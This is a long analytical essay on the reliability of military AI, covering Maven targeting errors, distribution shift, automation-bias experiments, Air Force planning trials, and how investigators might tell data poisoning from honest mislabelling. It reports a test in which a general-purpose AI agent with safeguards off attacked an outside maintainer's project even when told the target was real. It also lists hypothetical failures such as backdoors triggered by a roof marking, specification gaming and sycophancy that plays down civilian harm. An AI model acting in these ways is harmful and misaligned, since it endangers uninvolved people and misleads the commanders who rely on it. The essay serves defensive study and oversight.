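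The testers had connected the agent to the internet and switched off the safeguards that normally limit its use for cyberattacks. Both choices can make sense in a test of a model's capabilities, but together they let a test reach an outsider who had not agreed to take part. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall, so a simple misunderstanding about whether the project was real does not seem to explain the behaviour.

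In this incident, unlike at Minab, the model's own behaviour was a direct cause. The incident is also hard to classify as either an accident or an attack, because the maintainer faced an attempt to corrupt shared software much like those Lohn feared from foreign intelligence services, yet no person had set out to attack the project. It happened in a test of a general-purpose model, not in a military system, so it is at most a warning about agents that armed forces may one day connect to live networks.

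### What cases cannot show

Investigators choose cases because something went badly wrong. They seldom look at the days when the same crew correctly identified an airliner using the same displays. A case can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but estimating the failure rate also requires knowing how many times the system could have failed. The Patriot record shows how much the rate depends on what is counted as a chance to fail.

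| What one counts | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition missions | 41,000 | 2 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings, if each of 62 batteries could have seen every mission | About 2.5 million | 2 | About 1 in 1.3 million |
| Targets Patriot fired at: nine missiles and two aircraft | 11 | 2 | 18 per cent |

All three rates come from the same war. The Defense Science Board used the enormous number of possible sightings to explain how even a very unlikely error could cause a disaster. A pilot would care most about the first rate, but a Patriot crew about to fire would care about the third, since it suggests that nearly one target in five was friendly.

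For Maven, even the number of errors is unknown. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission examined two strikes in February, one on the school and one on a sports facility. The war began on the last day of that month, so both strikes happened on its first day, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. Two in 1,000 is 0.2 per cent, but two is a minimum count that includes only serious errors that outsiders noticed and investigated. Reports would probably never mention a missile that destroyed an empty warehouse because of an equally old entry, or a school that Maven helped to take off the list.

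*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examines the early use of Maven in Somalia rather than a single case. It found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced that harm. This challenges the assumption that better software must mean fewer deaths, but it does not prove that Maven caused the rise. The United States relaxed its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, and more strikes under looser rules could raise the number of deaths by themselves. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar strikes with and without Maven, and the records needed for this are mostly secret.

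Hindsight affects case reports as well. The playground markings in the 2018 picture look unmistakable to anyone who knows the building was a school. An analyst with several hundred pictures to check that week might have seen only coloured shapes on concrete. The 2019 note is better evidence that the mistake was avoidable, because its author did not know what would happen later.

Organisations can also leave embarrassing facts out of their official reports. The Navy's public account of the Vincennes did not say that the cruiser was in Iranian waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, who was the country's top military officer when the ship fired, acknowledged on television in 1992 that it had been there. The leaks about Minab, by contrast, come from unnamed people, some of whom may prefer to blame an old database, a rival agency or a contractor's software.

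Regular testing could show how often systems fail, which accidents cannot, if testers recorded successes as well as failures. But the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports and is cutting the independent office that oversees the armed services' tests and assesses the results, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money.

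## Field tests and experiments on how people use machine advice

Testers can change the conditions in which a system works and count how many more errors it makes. Researchers can also test people by giving them good and bad advice from a machine and recording how they use it.

### A detector taken from desert to snow

Suppose engineers test a tank detector on 1,000 clear desert pictures, half showing a tank and half a civilian truck. An army then uses the detector in a snowy country, where someone tests it again on 1,000 pictures with the same mix.

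| | Desert | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks found, out of 500 | 450 | 150 |
| Tanks missed | 50 | 350 |
| Trucks mistaken for tanks, out of 500 | 25 | 100 |
| Total errors | 75 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 55% |

The detector's parameters are the same in both columns. In the desert it could find tanks by their dark hulls and hard shadows, but snow hides both. This is distribution shift, and the original test could not reveal it because every picture was taken in the desert.

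Adding a few snowy pictures to the test does not help much if the engineers report only one score. Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

$$A=\sum_k w_k a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the accuracy in condition $k$ and $w_k$ is that condition's share of the test. With 95 per cent desert and 5 per cent snow, the detector scores $0.95\times92.5+0.05\times55\approx90.6$ per cent. It would pass a contract that required 90 per cent, and then get nearly half its pictures wrong all winter.

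An average is even less informative when targets are rare. Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass through the snow and only 20 are tanks. At the rates in the table, the detector finds six tanks, misses 14 and mistakes 396 trucks for tanks, yet its accuracy is 79.5 per cent. A program that labelled every vehicle a truck would be 99 per cent accurate without finding any tanks. A buyer therefore needs separate figures for missed targets and false alarms in each condition in which the system will be used.

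### What military recognition tests found

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant, and it did well. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and it was right only about 25 per cent of the time. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the result does not show which change made the program less accurate.

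Simpson was more worried that the program remained about 90 per cent confident. A user who took that figure literally would expect ten errors in 100 answers but get about 75. People often use confidence scores to decide which outputs to check, and here the scores would have led them to accept wrong answers without checking them.

More varied training data would help, but the armed forces may have huge numbers of overhead pictures and very few from other angles. Foreign missile launchers are also harder to photograph than pedestrians. Developers therefore generate artificial pictures from real ones, although these may have the same gaps.

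Maven's published record is patchy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first algorithm, which went to the Middle East in December 2017, identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cites less favourable figures from Bloomberg. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. The 2017 and 2024 figures come from different tasks, so they do not show that Maven got worse. There is also no matching figure for soldiers in snow, who presumably find tanks harder to identify there too.

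Developers have had years to retrain these models, so the percentages are out of date. The problem remains, because every new theatre of war brings some combination of weather, camera and vehicle that the training data lacked.

In a more recent test, reported in Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), many general-purpose models marked the school at Minab as a target in satellite pictures. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 69 to 72 per cent of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). These results are a reason to doubt that a model would have caught the mistake from pictures alone. However, Vals AI did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or real military workflows, and the results do not give an error rate for Maven.

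### Boats and drones

Trials of unmanned vehicles test much more than recognition. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by Dawn, describes two accidents. In July 2025 the Navy ran a test off California to show off its best autonomous boats. One stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, an autonomous vessel under tow suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat that was towing it and throwing that boat's captain into the sea. The captain was rescued.

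A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Testing each program separately could easily miss such breakdowns.

Reported results for Lattice, a software platform from the arms company Anduril, have differed widely between uses. It had a perfect run against drones in a US Army test, according to a headline in OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025). The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported on a naval exercise in which boats relying on Lattice failed and crews spent the night towing them ashore. According to the Journal's account, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss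 of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Both results can be right. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military system does not always transfer to another, and the same goes for praise. A perfect run can also be weak evidence of reliability if it is short. Ten successes in ten trials, for example, are compatible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level with a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

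Anduril told Reuters that the failures the agency had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. It added that its Altius drone had flown for more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results for those flights, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Flight hours do not show how many flights failed, since a drone can fly for a long time before failing at its task.

*Prototype Warfare*, a November 2026 article by Josh Richards in The Maritime Executive, describes the newest trials, which are larger than earlier ones. Seven companies are testing medium-sized unmanned vessels at sea. The Navy wants ships that can carry up to 25 tons of cargo for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of up to about eight feet. Richards points out that a long voyage proves the engineering, but commanders also need to know how to use such a vessel when communications get worse. Learning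 this requires repeated exercises alongside ordinary warships.

In September, while demonstrations due to end in December were still under way, the Navy announced contracts with three firms for 30 medium unmanned vessels (Ceder 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*). Some smaller craft have passed their tests. The shipbuilder HII announced in August that a small autonomous boat had completed its prototype project with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, according to a press release in Seapower Magazine (*HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy*, 2026), though this is a weaker result than a published failure rate. In a report made public in June, the Government Accountability Office concluded that the Navy needed a better process for developing autonomous systems (Ceder 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*).

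### Volunteers and a machine's advice

An unreliable recogniser does less harm if its users know when to overrule it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on whether people know this. The researchers recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

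Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten rounds that counted, they had seven or ten seconds, and the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden. After each answer, most participants received a suggestion, which they could accept or ignore. It came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as extensively tested or still in training. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was correct.

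People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. Horowitz and Kahn expected that people with a little knowledge of AI would rely on it most, and the results fit this expectation. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant switched answers after advice from the algorithm.

| Measure of background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
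| Familiarity (had heard or read about it) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (had programmed or used it) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Other effects were smaller than one might expect. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by about 3.5. After advice from the algorithm, people who had got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

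Switching answers does not in itself show automation bias, because someone who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the machine well. Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring errors in an appendix, where they compare switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, corrections made up about half of these switches for those with the least background in AI and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This is more useful to a defence ministry than the headline result because it suggests that experience helps people judge when to take the machine's advice.

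The volunteers also did barely better than chance during practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would give 2.5. It is sensible for someone that close to guessing to take advice from a supposedly well-trained algorithm. The practice scores make it hard to accept Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public is a reasonable stand-in because the personnel who identify aircraft are fairly junior and there is no reason to expect them to differ. A trained operator should do much better than chance, and in this experiment people who did better relied less on the algorithm.

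Studies of military personnel are therefore more relevant, if the task resembles their work. Wood and colleagues cite Lushenko (2026), an empirical analysis of how AI affects strategic decisions in the US military. Strategic judgement is very different from identifying an aircraft in seven seconds, so neither study can substitute for the other.

### Rejecting sound advice

People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and ignore a machine that is more reliable than they are. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter jets, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. It also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that less than 2 per cent of the Pentagon's workforce used AI at work. More than 2 million people have since used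 GenAI.mil in a single week, so reluctance to try the tools has faded. But the number of users doesn't show whether people reject good answers once they have them.

Always following the invented detector and always ignoring it both lead to avoidable errors. Suppose an analyst working alone gets 80 per cent of pictures right in any weather. Ignoring the detector in the desert raises the analyst's errors from 75 to 200 per 1,000 pictures, while following it in snow raises them from 200 to 450. A general warning to be careful with AI is not enough, because the analyst needs to know which conditions the detector can handle.

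### What a reviewer can catch

Official descriptions of these systems emphasize the person who checks the output. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final strike decision to an operator, according to a report carried by Air Force Times. CSIS concludes that, because people validate its labels, Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting might become too fast for people to authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To decide between these arguments, researchers would need to measure the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at operational speed.

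The time available to check each target supports the critics. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of experiments called Scarlet Dragon. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a goal of 1,000 targets an hour. A cell of 20 people, each checking different targets and doing nothing else, would have 72 seconds for each. GZERO Media (2026) cites the reporter Katrina Manson, who says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If 20 people shared those 5,000 over 12-hour shifts, they would have just under three minutes per target. That may be enough time to spot a label on the wrong vehicle, but not to find out whether a building has changed hands since somebody last updated its record. Manson also reports that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

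More time would not help a reviewer much if the reviewer had only the data that the machine had used. If the 2024 figures applied to the same 100 tanks, soldiers would miss 16 and Maven 40. If the misses were unrelated, about six tanks would escape both. If the same snow and camouflage nets hid tanks from both, all 16 that the soldiers missed could be among Maven's 40, and using both would find no more tanks than the soldiers found alone.

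The order of work also matters. A reviewer who looks only at the boxes Maven draws will never see the 40 tanks it missed, so even a perfect reviewer would find at most 60, compared with 84 for soldiers who examined every picture themselves. Maven is needed because soldiers can't examine every picture, but checking its boxes can only reduce false alarms, not misses.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment gave their own answer before they saw the algorithm's, whereas someone reviewing a labeled box on a screen sees the machine's answer first. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly a label influences people in ordinary use.

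Reviewers are most likely to help when they have information the machine lacked, such as another sensor or, at Minab, the analyst's note about the school. They also need some idea of what a right answer would look like. Luke Cropsey, the Air Force officer responsible for the service's future battle network, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that in narrow uses, operators still have a fairly good intuition about what the results should be and can check the machine's work. By the same reasoning, a tool that combines 179 data sources is much harder to check.

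### Planning tools against staff officers

In 2025, the Air Force tested machine advice on serving personnel in three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The tools produced courses of action, or detailed plans for problems such as how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft available.

In the second experiment, people using traditional methods wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Errors like these are more dangerous than obvious ones because they are harder to catch.

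The U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon) gives a more favourable official account, in which the software was about as accurate as people. This need not contradict Claude, since the human plans may have had mistakes too. The department also says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of 6,000 solutions were invalid, 1,800 would be bad plans, and a person checking all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each.

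The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team brought tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report, Henley writes that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote. The people took about 19 minutes, and the tools took less than one. The organisers saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce.

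Several features of the experiment favoured the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who led it, discussed most of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, including some about electronic warfare and a drifting Navy ship, and put the participants under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, which computers retained better than people did. The company with the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them. The figures also compare the best of several tools with people's overall performance of 48 per cent, and the best human team might have scored higher.

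Weather is a more serious gap, because it had caused the kind of mistake Claude described in the second experiment. The simulation in the third could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that the developers had fixed the problem. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

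Officers who write valid plans for an unfamiliar problem only about half the time may also struggle to recognise an invalid plan from a machine. Judging a plan is usually easier than writing one, but the published results do not include how many bad machine plans the participants caught. According to those results, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived sceptical, found some outputs to be "about 80% solutions" and came to trust the tools as a starting point. Such trust is a reasonable response to good software, but it can also lead people to stop checking for what is missing.

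### Failure modes that nobody has measured in command

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list ways systems built on advanced models could fail. They write that researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments with such models and that these failures could plausibly affect military use. The military examples are mostly their own illustrations, so the evidence for military effects looks quite different from the evidence for the technical failures.

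| Failure mode | Example or explanation in the memo | Evidence from military tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning and hidden backdoors | A model targets allied forces when a trigger appears | Laboratory experiments on vehicle recognisers |
| Misleading inputs | An enemy feeds in false sensor data | RAND's field test, in which printed patches worked only at low altitude |
| Specification gaming | A model learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm | Illustration |
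| Goal misgeneralisation | A model rewarded for following doctrine does badly against irregular tactics | Illustration |
| Sycophancy | A model plays down likely civilian harm because its users want to strike | Illustration |
| Escalation | A model recommends steps that make tactical sense and widen the war | Simulated nuclear crises |
| Automation bias | Users stop checking, especially when one recommendation hides many steps of analysis | Experiments with volunteers, and accidents such as the Patriot shootings |
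| Deskilling | Officers lose the ability to make the assessment themselves | Argument |

Tests of language models provide the most direct support for the claim about escalation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which models in simulated nuclear crises showed a pronounced bias towards escalation when time was short. Even if that result is solid, it shows only what a model recommends in a game. An officer might reject the recommendation, or find that all three options on the screen were more aggressive than the staff would have suggested. Testing how officers respond would require people and models in the same simulation.

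Sycophancy deserves more attention than it gets because it would make human review fail in a different way. If a commander checks a casualty estimate by asking the model whether it is sure, the model may give the answer the commander hoped for.

### Volunteers, exercises and real command

The volunteers in the nine-country study risked nothing by being wrong and had no superior waiting for an answer. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, but they could also make it harder to hold up a strike because of a vague doubt. The volunteers also had no history with the algorithm, so the experiment could not measure the complacency that might build up over hundreds of correct recommendations. The study is good evidence that background and confidence affect how people use advice, but its percentages are not a sound basis for estimating how often a targeting cell will err.

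DASH resembled real command more closely, with trained operators, time pressure and allied personnel taking part. But it used unclassified substitutes for the real networks, partly because certifying new software for classified networks can take months. Operators therefore lacked the displays and performance data they normally rely on, and the tools were not tested with the missing and contradictory records of a real war.

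The armed forces could run a better experiment with the equipment they already have. During an exercise, they could give experienced targeting staff the ordinary Maven screens and plant a known number of errors, some obvious and others mundane, such as a seven-year-old photograph. They could vary the pace and give half the staff a source of information that Maven lacks. The staff should not know how many errors to expect, and most lists should contain very few. A reviewer who approved every target on a list of 1,000 with five errors would be right 99.5 per cent of the time, so reviewers should be scored on how many of the errors they find.

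## Telling poisoning from accident, and what officials are advised to do

A reviewer who catches a wrong label can correct it without knowing what caused it. If a model keeps making the same mistake, somebody has to find out why, and the model contains little evidence of the cause. Training adjusts the parameters to fit a false label in the same way whether a spy entered it deliberately or a clerk entered it by mistake.

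It can even be hard to decide what counts as an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of specialists, gives the example of sunglasses, which make a person harder for a face-recognition system to identify, though most people who wear them aren't trying to evade it. A soldier who covers a lorry with a net to hide it from pilots may also hide it from an image-recognition system without knowing that the system exists.

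### A recogniser that stops finding rocket launchers

Suppose an army's drones carry a model that detects truck-mounted rocket launchers. In April it detects 90 out of 100. In September the army retrains it with 30,000 new pictures, 4,000 of them from an outside contractor. In October the unit moves north, and ground patrols keep finding launchers that the drones missed. Analysts check the October pictures by hand and find that the model is detecting only 55 launchers in 100.

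The model may have failed because the mud and low light of a northern autumn hide the features it relied on. The training pictures may be out of date, because the enemy has since fitted the launchers with a different cab. The contractor's staff may have mislabelled launchers as civilian lorries by mistake, or someone there may have done so on purpose to plant a backdoor. The enemy may also have found a paint pattern that fools a soundly trained model, which would be evasion.

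For the easiest check, the analysts run the April and October pictures through both the April model and the retrained one. The table shows three invented results, as the number of launchers found out of 100.

| What the result suggests | April model, April pictures | April model, October pictures | Retrained model, April pictures | Retrained model, October pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something changed outside the model | 90 | 58 | 89 | 55 |
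| The retraining did general damage | 90 | 88 | 60 | 57 |
| The retrained model mishandles something in the October pictures | 90 | 88 | 89 | 55 |

With 100 launchers in each test, chance could easily explain a difference of two or three, but not a fall from 90 to 55.

If both models fail on the October pictures, the September data are probably not to blame. Pictures of the old cab in mud and of the new cab in good light would show whether the weather or the cab matters more. But both models failing would not rule out poisoning, because a backdoor planted before April would produce the same figures if its trigger first appeared in October. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning and warns that it leaves defenders unsure whether a model or dataset is clean.

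If the retrained model does badly on both sets of pictures, the likely cause is a software fault or many wrong labels. A careful attacker would avoid this result because it is easy to notice. Banerjee and Aarne also consider sabotage that lowers a model's general performance relatively easy to detect.

If only the retrained model fails, and only on the October pictures, a backdoor is a serious possibility. Honest mistakes in labelling muddy launchers could produce the same results, and so could a paint pattern designed specifically to fool the retrained model. The analysts need other checks to distinguish between these explanations.

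Officials can start by checking where the data came from. Suppose they find 60 launchers labelled "civilian lorry" in a contractor's batch of data, all entered from one employee's account. That would show where the wrong labels came from, but not why they were entered. An employee who had misread the instructions would leave the same records, and a saboteur might have used a colleague's account.

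The army can then repeat the September training without the contractor's 4,000 pictures. Results vary between runs, so it should do this several times and, for comparison, also train without 4,000 other pictures chosen at random. If the model recovers only when the contractor's pictures are missing, those pictures caused the failure, whether their labels were careless or malicious. If the model does not recover, the analysts have suspected the wrong batch, or there is poison in more than one place. This check is practical for a small recogniser. For larger models, Musser and colleagues note that retraining can be very expensive or impossible, and that it may make the model worse at its ordinary work.

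Finally, the analysts look for a trigger. They notice that most of the missed launchers have a white square on the roof. They paste the square into April pictures of 100 launchers that the retrained model had recognised, and the model now misses 92 of them. When they paint the square out of the October pictures, the model finds the launchers again. The square doesn't affect the April model, so the retrained model must have learned to react to it in September. All 60 mislabelled launchers have the square.

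Even this could be an accident. Aid convoys may use white squares, and the enemy may have painted the same squares on its launchers to disguise them as aid lorries. In that case an employee was fooled by the paint and mislabelled the pictures used to train the model, but nobody meant to poison the data. The squares might settle the matter, because identical pixels in pictures taken from different angles would mean that somebody added them with software. Without a clue like that, proving intent takes a confession, evidence of a payment or an intercepted message, and finding those is a job for counter-intelligence. A search that finds no trigger proves little, because the TrojAI detectors did so badly on unfamiliar models.

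### How sure the investigators can be

Suppose that before the checks the investigators put the chance of an honest labelling mistake at 20 per cent and the chance of poisoning at 5 per cent. Suppose also that the mislabelled pictures would share one conspicuous mark in 80 per cent of poisonings, but in only 5 per cent of honest mistakes. Once the investigators have ruled out everything else, the chance of poisoning is

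$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.20\times0.05}=80\ \text{per cent}.$$

If the investigators had started at 1 per cent for poisoning and 24 per cent for a mistake, the same evidence would raise the probability of poisoning to only 40 per cent. Real investigators have almost no past cases to estimate these numbers from. Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution of poisoning as immature and costly.

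A quicker rule comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. A slow decline in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift, another name for distribution shift, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to come from an attack.

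The rule is useful for deciding what to check first, but it is a poor basis for concluding whether data was poisoned. The same guidance describes a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, an innocent but very abrupt change. Moving a unit north in October is also abrupt. Conversely, Conti's proposal for covert poisoning has an agent corrupt the data gradually, which would look like drift.

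### The cost of a wrong verdict

The army can fix much of the problem without deciding whether anybody meant harm. It can go back to the April model, remove the contractor's pictures and warn its units. Intent matters more when a government decides how to treat another government, and in a crisis it may have to decide before the investigators have an answer. Replaying pictures might take hours and retraining a small model a few days, but finding out whether someone paid the contractor's employee could take months.

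Mistaking an accident for an attack is the more dangerous error in the short run. Armed forces often try to blind an enemy's sensors before they strike, so a commander who thinks the enemy has sabotaged the drones may expect missiles to follow and want to fire first. *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that weapons on high alert could misidentify a routine incident as an attack and even respond automatically. When it was published, nuclear command systems in both countries still required a human decision, but shipboard defence systems did not.

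An honest explanation might not calm the other side. Retired Chinese military leaders told the commentary's author that they saw American principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith way to avoid negotiated limits on autonomous weapons. If an American drone hit a Chinese boat, officers who held that view would probably not believe its recognition system had failed.

Mistaking an attack for an accident causes harm later. If the army attributes the 60 wrong labels to carelessness, it may correct them and keep the contractor. The same employee's labels could be in several other models, and the enemy would have learned that the method works.

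Officials should therefore need much less evidence to quarantine data than to accuse another state. An 80 per cent chance of poisoning is plenty of reason to pull the contractor's pictures from every system that used them, but retaliating on the same evidence would carry a one in five chance of punishing a country for a clerk's mistake.

### What the official documents require

The NSA guidance is the most detailed of the official documents on training data. It recommends a ledger that lets people add entries but not secretly change old ones, with each revision digitally signed by whoever makes it. It advises developers to verify the database before each training run, and to abort the run and audit the data if the check fails. It also advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this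 certification considerably, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can truthfully sign it.

The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but experiments published five months later by Souly and colleagues suggest that this gives little protection when the clean and poisoned examples are mixed. It recommends combining several models too, which may help little unless each learns from separate data, as in Levine and Feizi's voting method.

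The same spring, the US standards institute NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that gives developers and security staff a common vocabulary. According to NIST, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, adds misuse for generative models, and discusses the limits of existing defences. It would help two agencies mean the same thing by "poisoning", but it is not a guide to deciding whether an attack has happened.

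Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that selects its own target, but not decision-support systems, such as software that recommends targets to a person. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems, name one accountable person for each engagement with an AI-generated target, and keep logs that investigators can read.

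Congress has added requirements through the annual defence authorisation acts. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a copy of the text in an archive of AI laws, gives the Pentagon 180 days to adopt an AI security policy. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering and attacks through suppliers, set standards for testing and auditing, and require staff training. The list of threats does not include data poisoning by name. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) summarises a requirement for a security framework for the AI the Pentagon buys, in which officials weigh each measure's benefits against its cost.

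Section 1533 is closer to ordinary quality control. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a team from across the department that will write a common framework for assessing models. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for the framework. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives 2028 as the deadline for assessing major systems, by which time the Pentagon will have used Maven through at least one war.

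The Congressional Research Service also describes a ban on AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The ban keeps out models from suppliers that a hostile government might control, but it is crude because an American model can be trained on the same planted web page as a Chinese one.

Other sections of the act deal with oversight. According to Lawfare, Congress will see more of the Pentagon's legal analysis of autonomous weapons, and intelligence agencies must track how safe and effective their AI is and adopt testing standards based on risk. LawAI also lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the act's notable provisions.

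The next act may go further. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee proposed in May 2026 that the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 within a year and write rules for software that helps to develop targets or recommend strikes. It also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported separate action in the Senate in July. Negotiators have since combined the two chambers' work into one bill, whose text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December.

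Allied governments have mostly offered advice and principles. Three of them helped write the NSA guidance. NATO's 2021 principles commit members to reliable and traceable AI, and to being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

| Document | Binding on the Pentagon? | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA data-security guidance | No | Published May 2025 |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Final since March 2025, with a correction pending |
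| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | In force |
| 2026 defence authorisation act | Yes | Law since 18 December 2025; security policy due in mid-June 2026 and a report to Congress by 31 August |
| 2027 defence authorisation act | Not yet | Negotiated bill |
| NATO principles | A political commitment | Adopted in 2021 |

There appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the June and August deadlines.

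Most of these documents cover either attacks or faults, but not both. The army with the failing recogniser would therefore have to choose between its security office and its testing office before it knew whether the cause was an attack or a fault. The NSA guidance avoids this problem by covering poisoning and drift together.

### How well the measures fit the evidence

Provenance records are more useful for investigating a failure than for preventing one. Without them, the army could not have traced the 60 labels or known which pictures to leave out. The army also needs its old models and the pictures they processed, but the advice on training data does not fully cover keeping these. The House proposal for rapid deployment includes a register of each model's versions and performance, which would help if the department also kept the models.

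Independent testing is best supported as a safeguard against accidents, since a test under new conditions exposed the weakness of the Air Force's recogniser. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests, so testers also need to attack the models. Banerjee and Aarne propose that private security companies try to poison leading models while teams from the intelligence agencies test the developers' computer systems. In 2023, Musser and colleagues urged governments not only to write standards but also to provide places for testing.

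Fallback procedures work whatever the cause, so they are especially useful when nobody knows whether a failure came from poisoning or an accident. Hershkovitz advises officials to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan for working under uncertainty. He also recommends war games in which the AI's output is plausible but unreliable. The army in the example could return to the April model and have people search the pictures for launchers. That search requires people who still know how to do it, and Shanahan's difficulty in finding trained targeteers suggests that such skills disappear quickly in peacetime. A fallback may not work in practice if nobody has rehearsed it at full speed.

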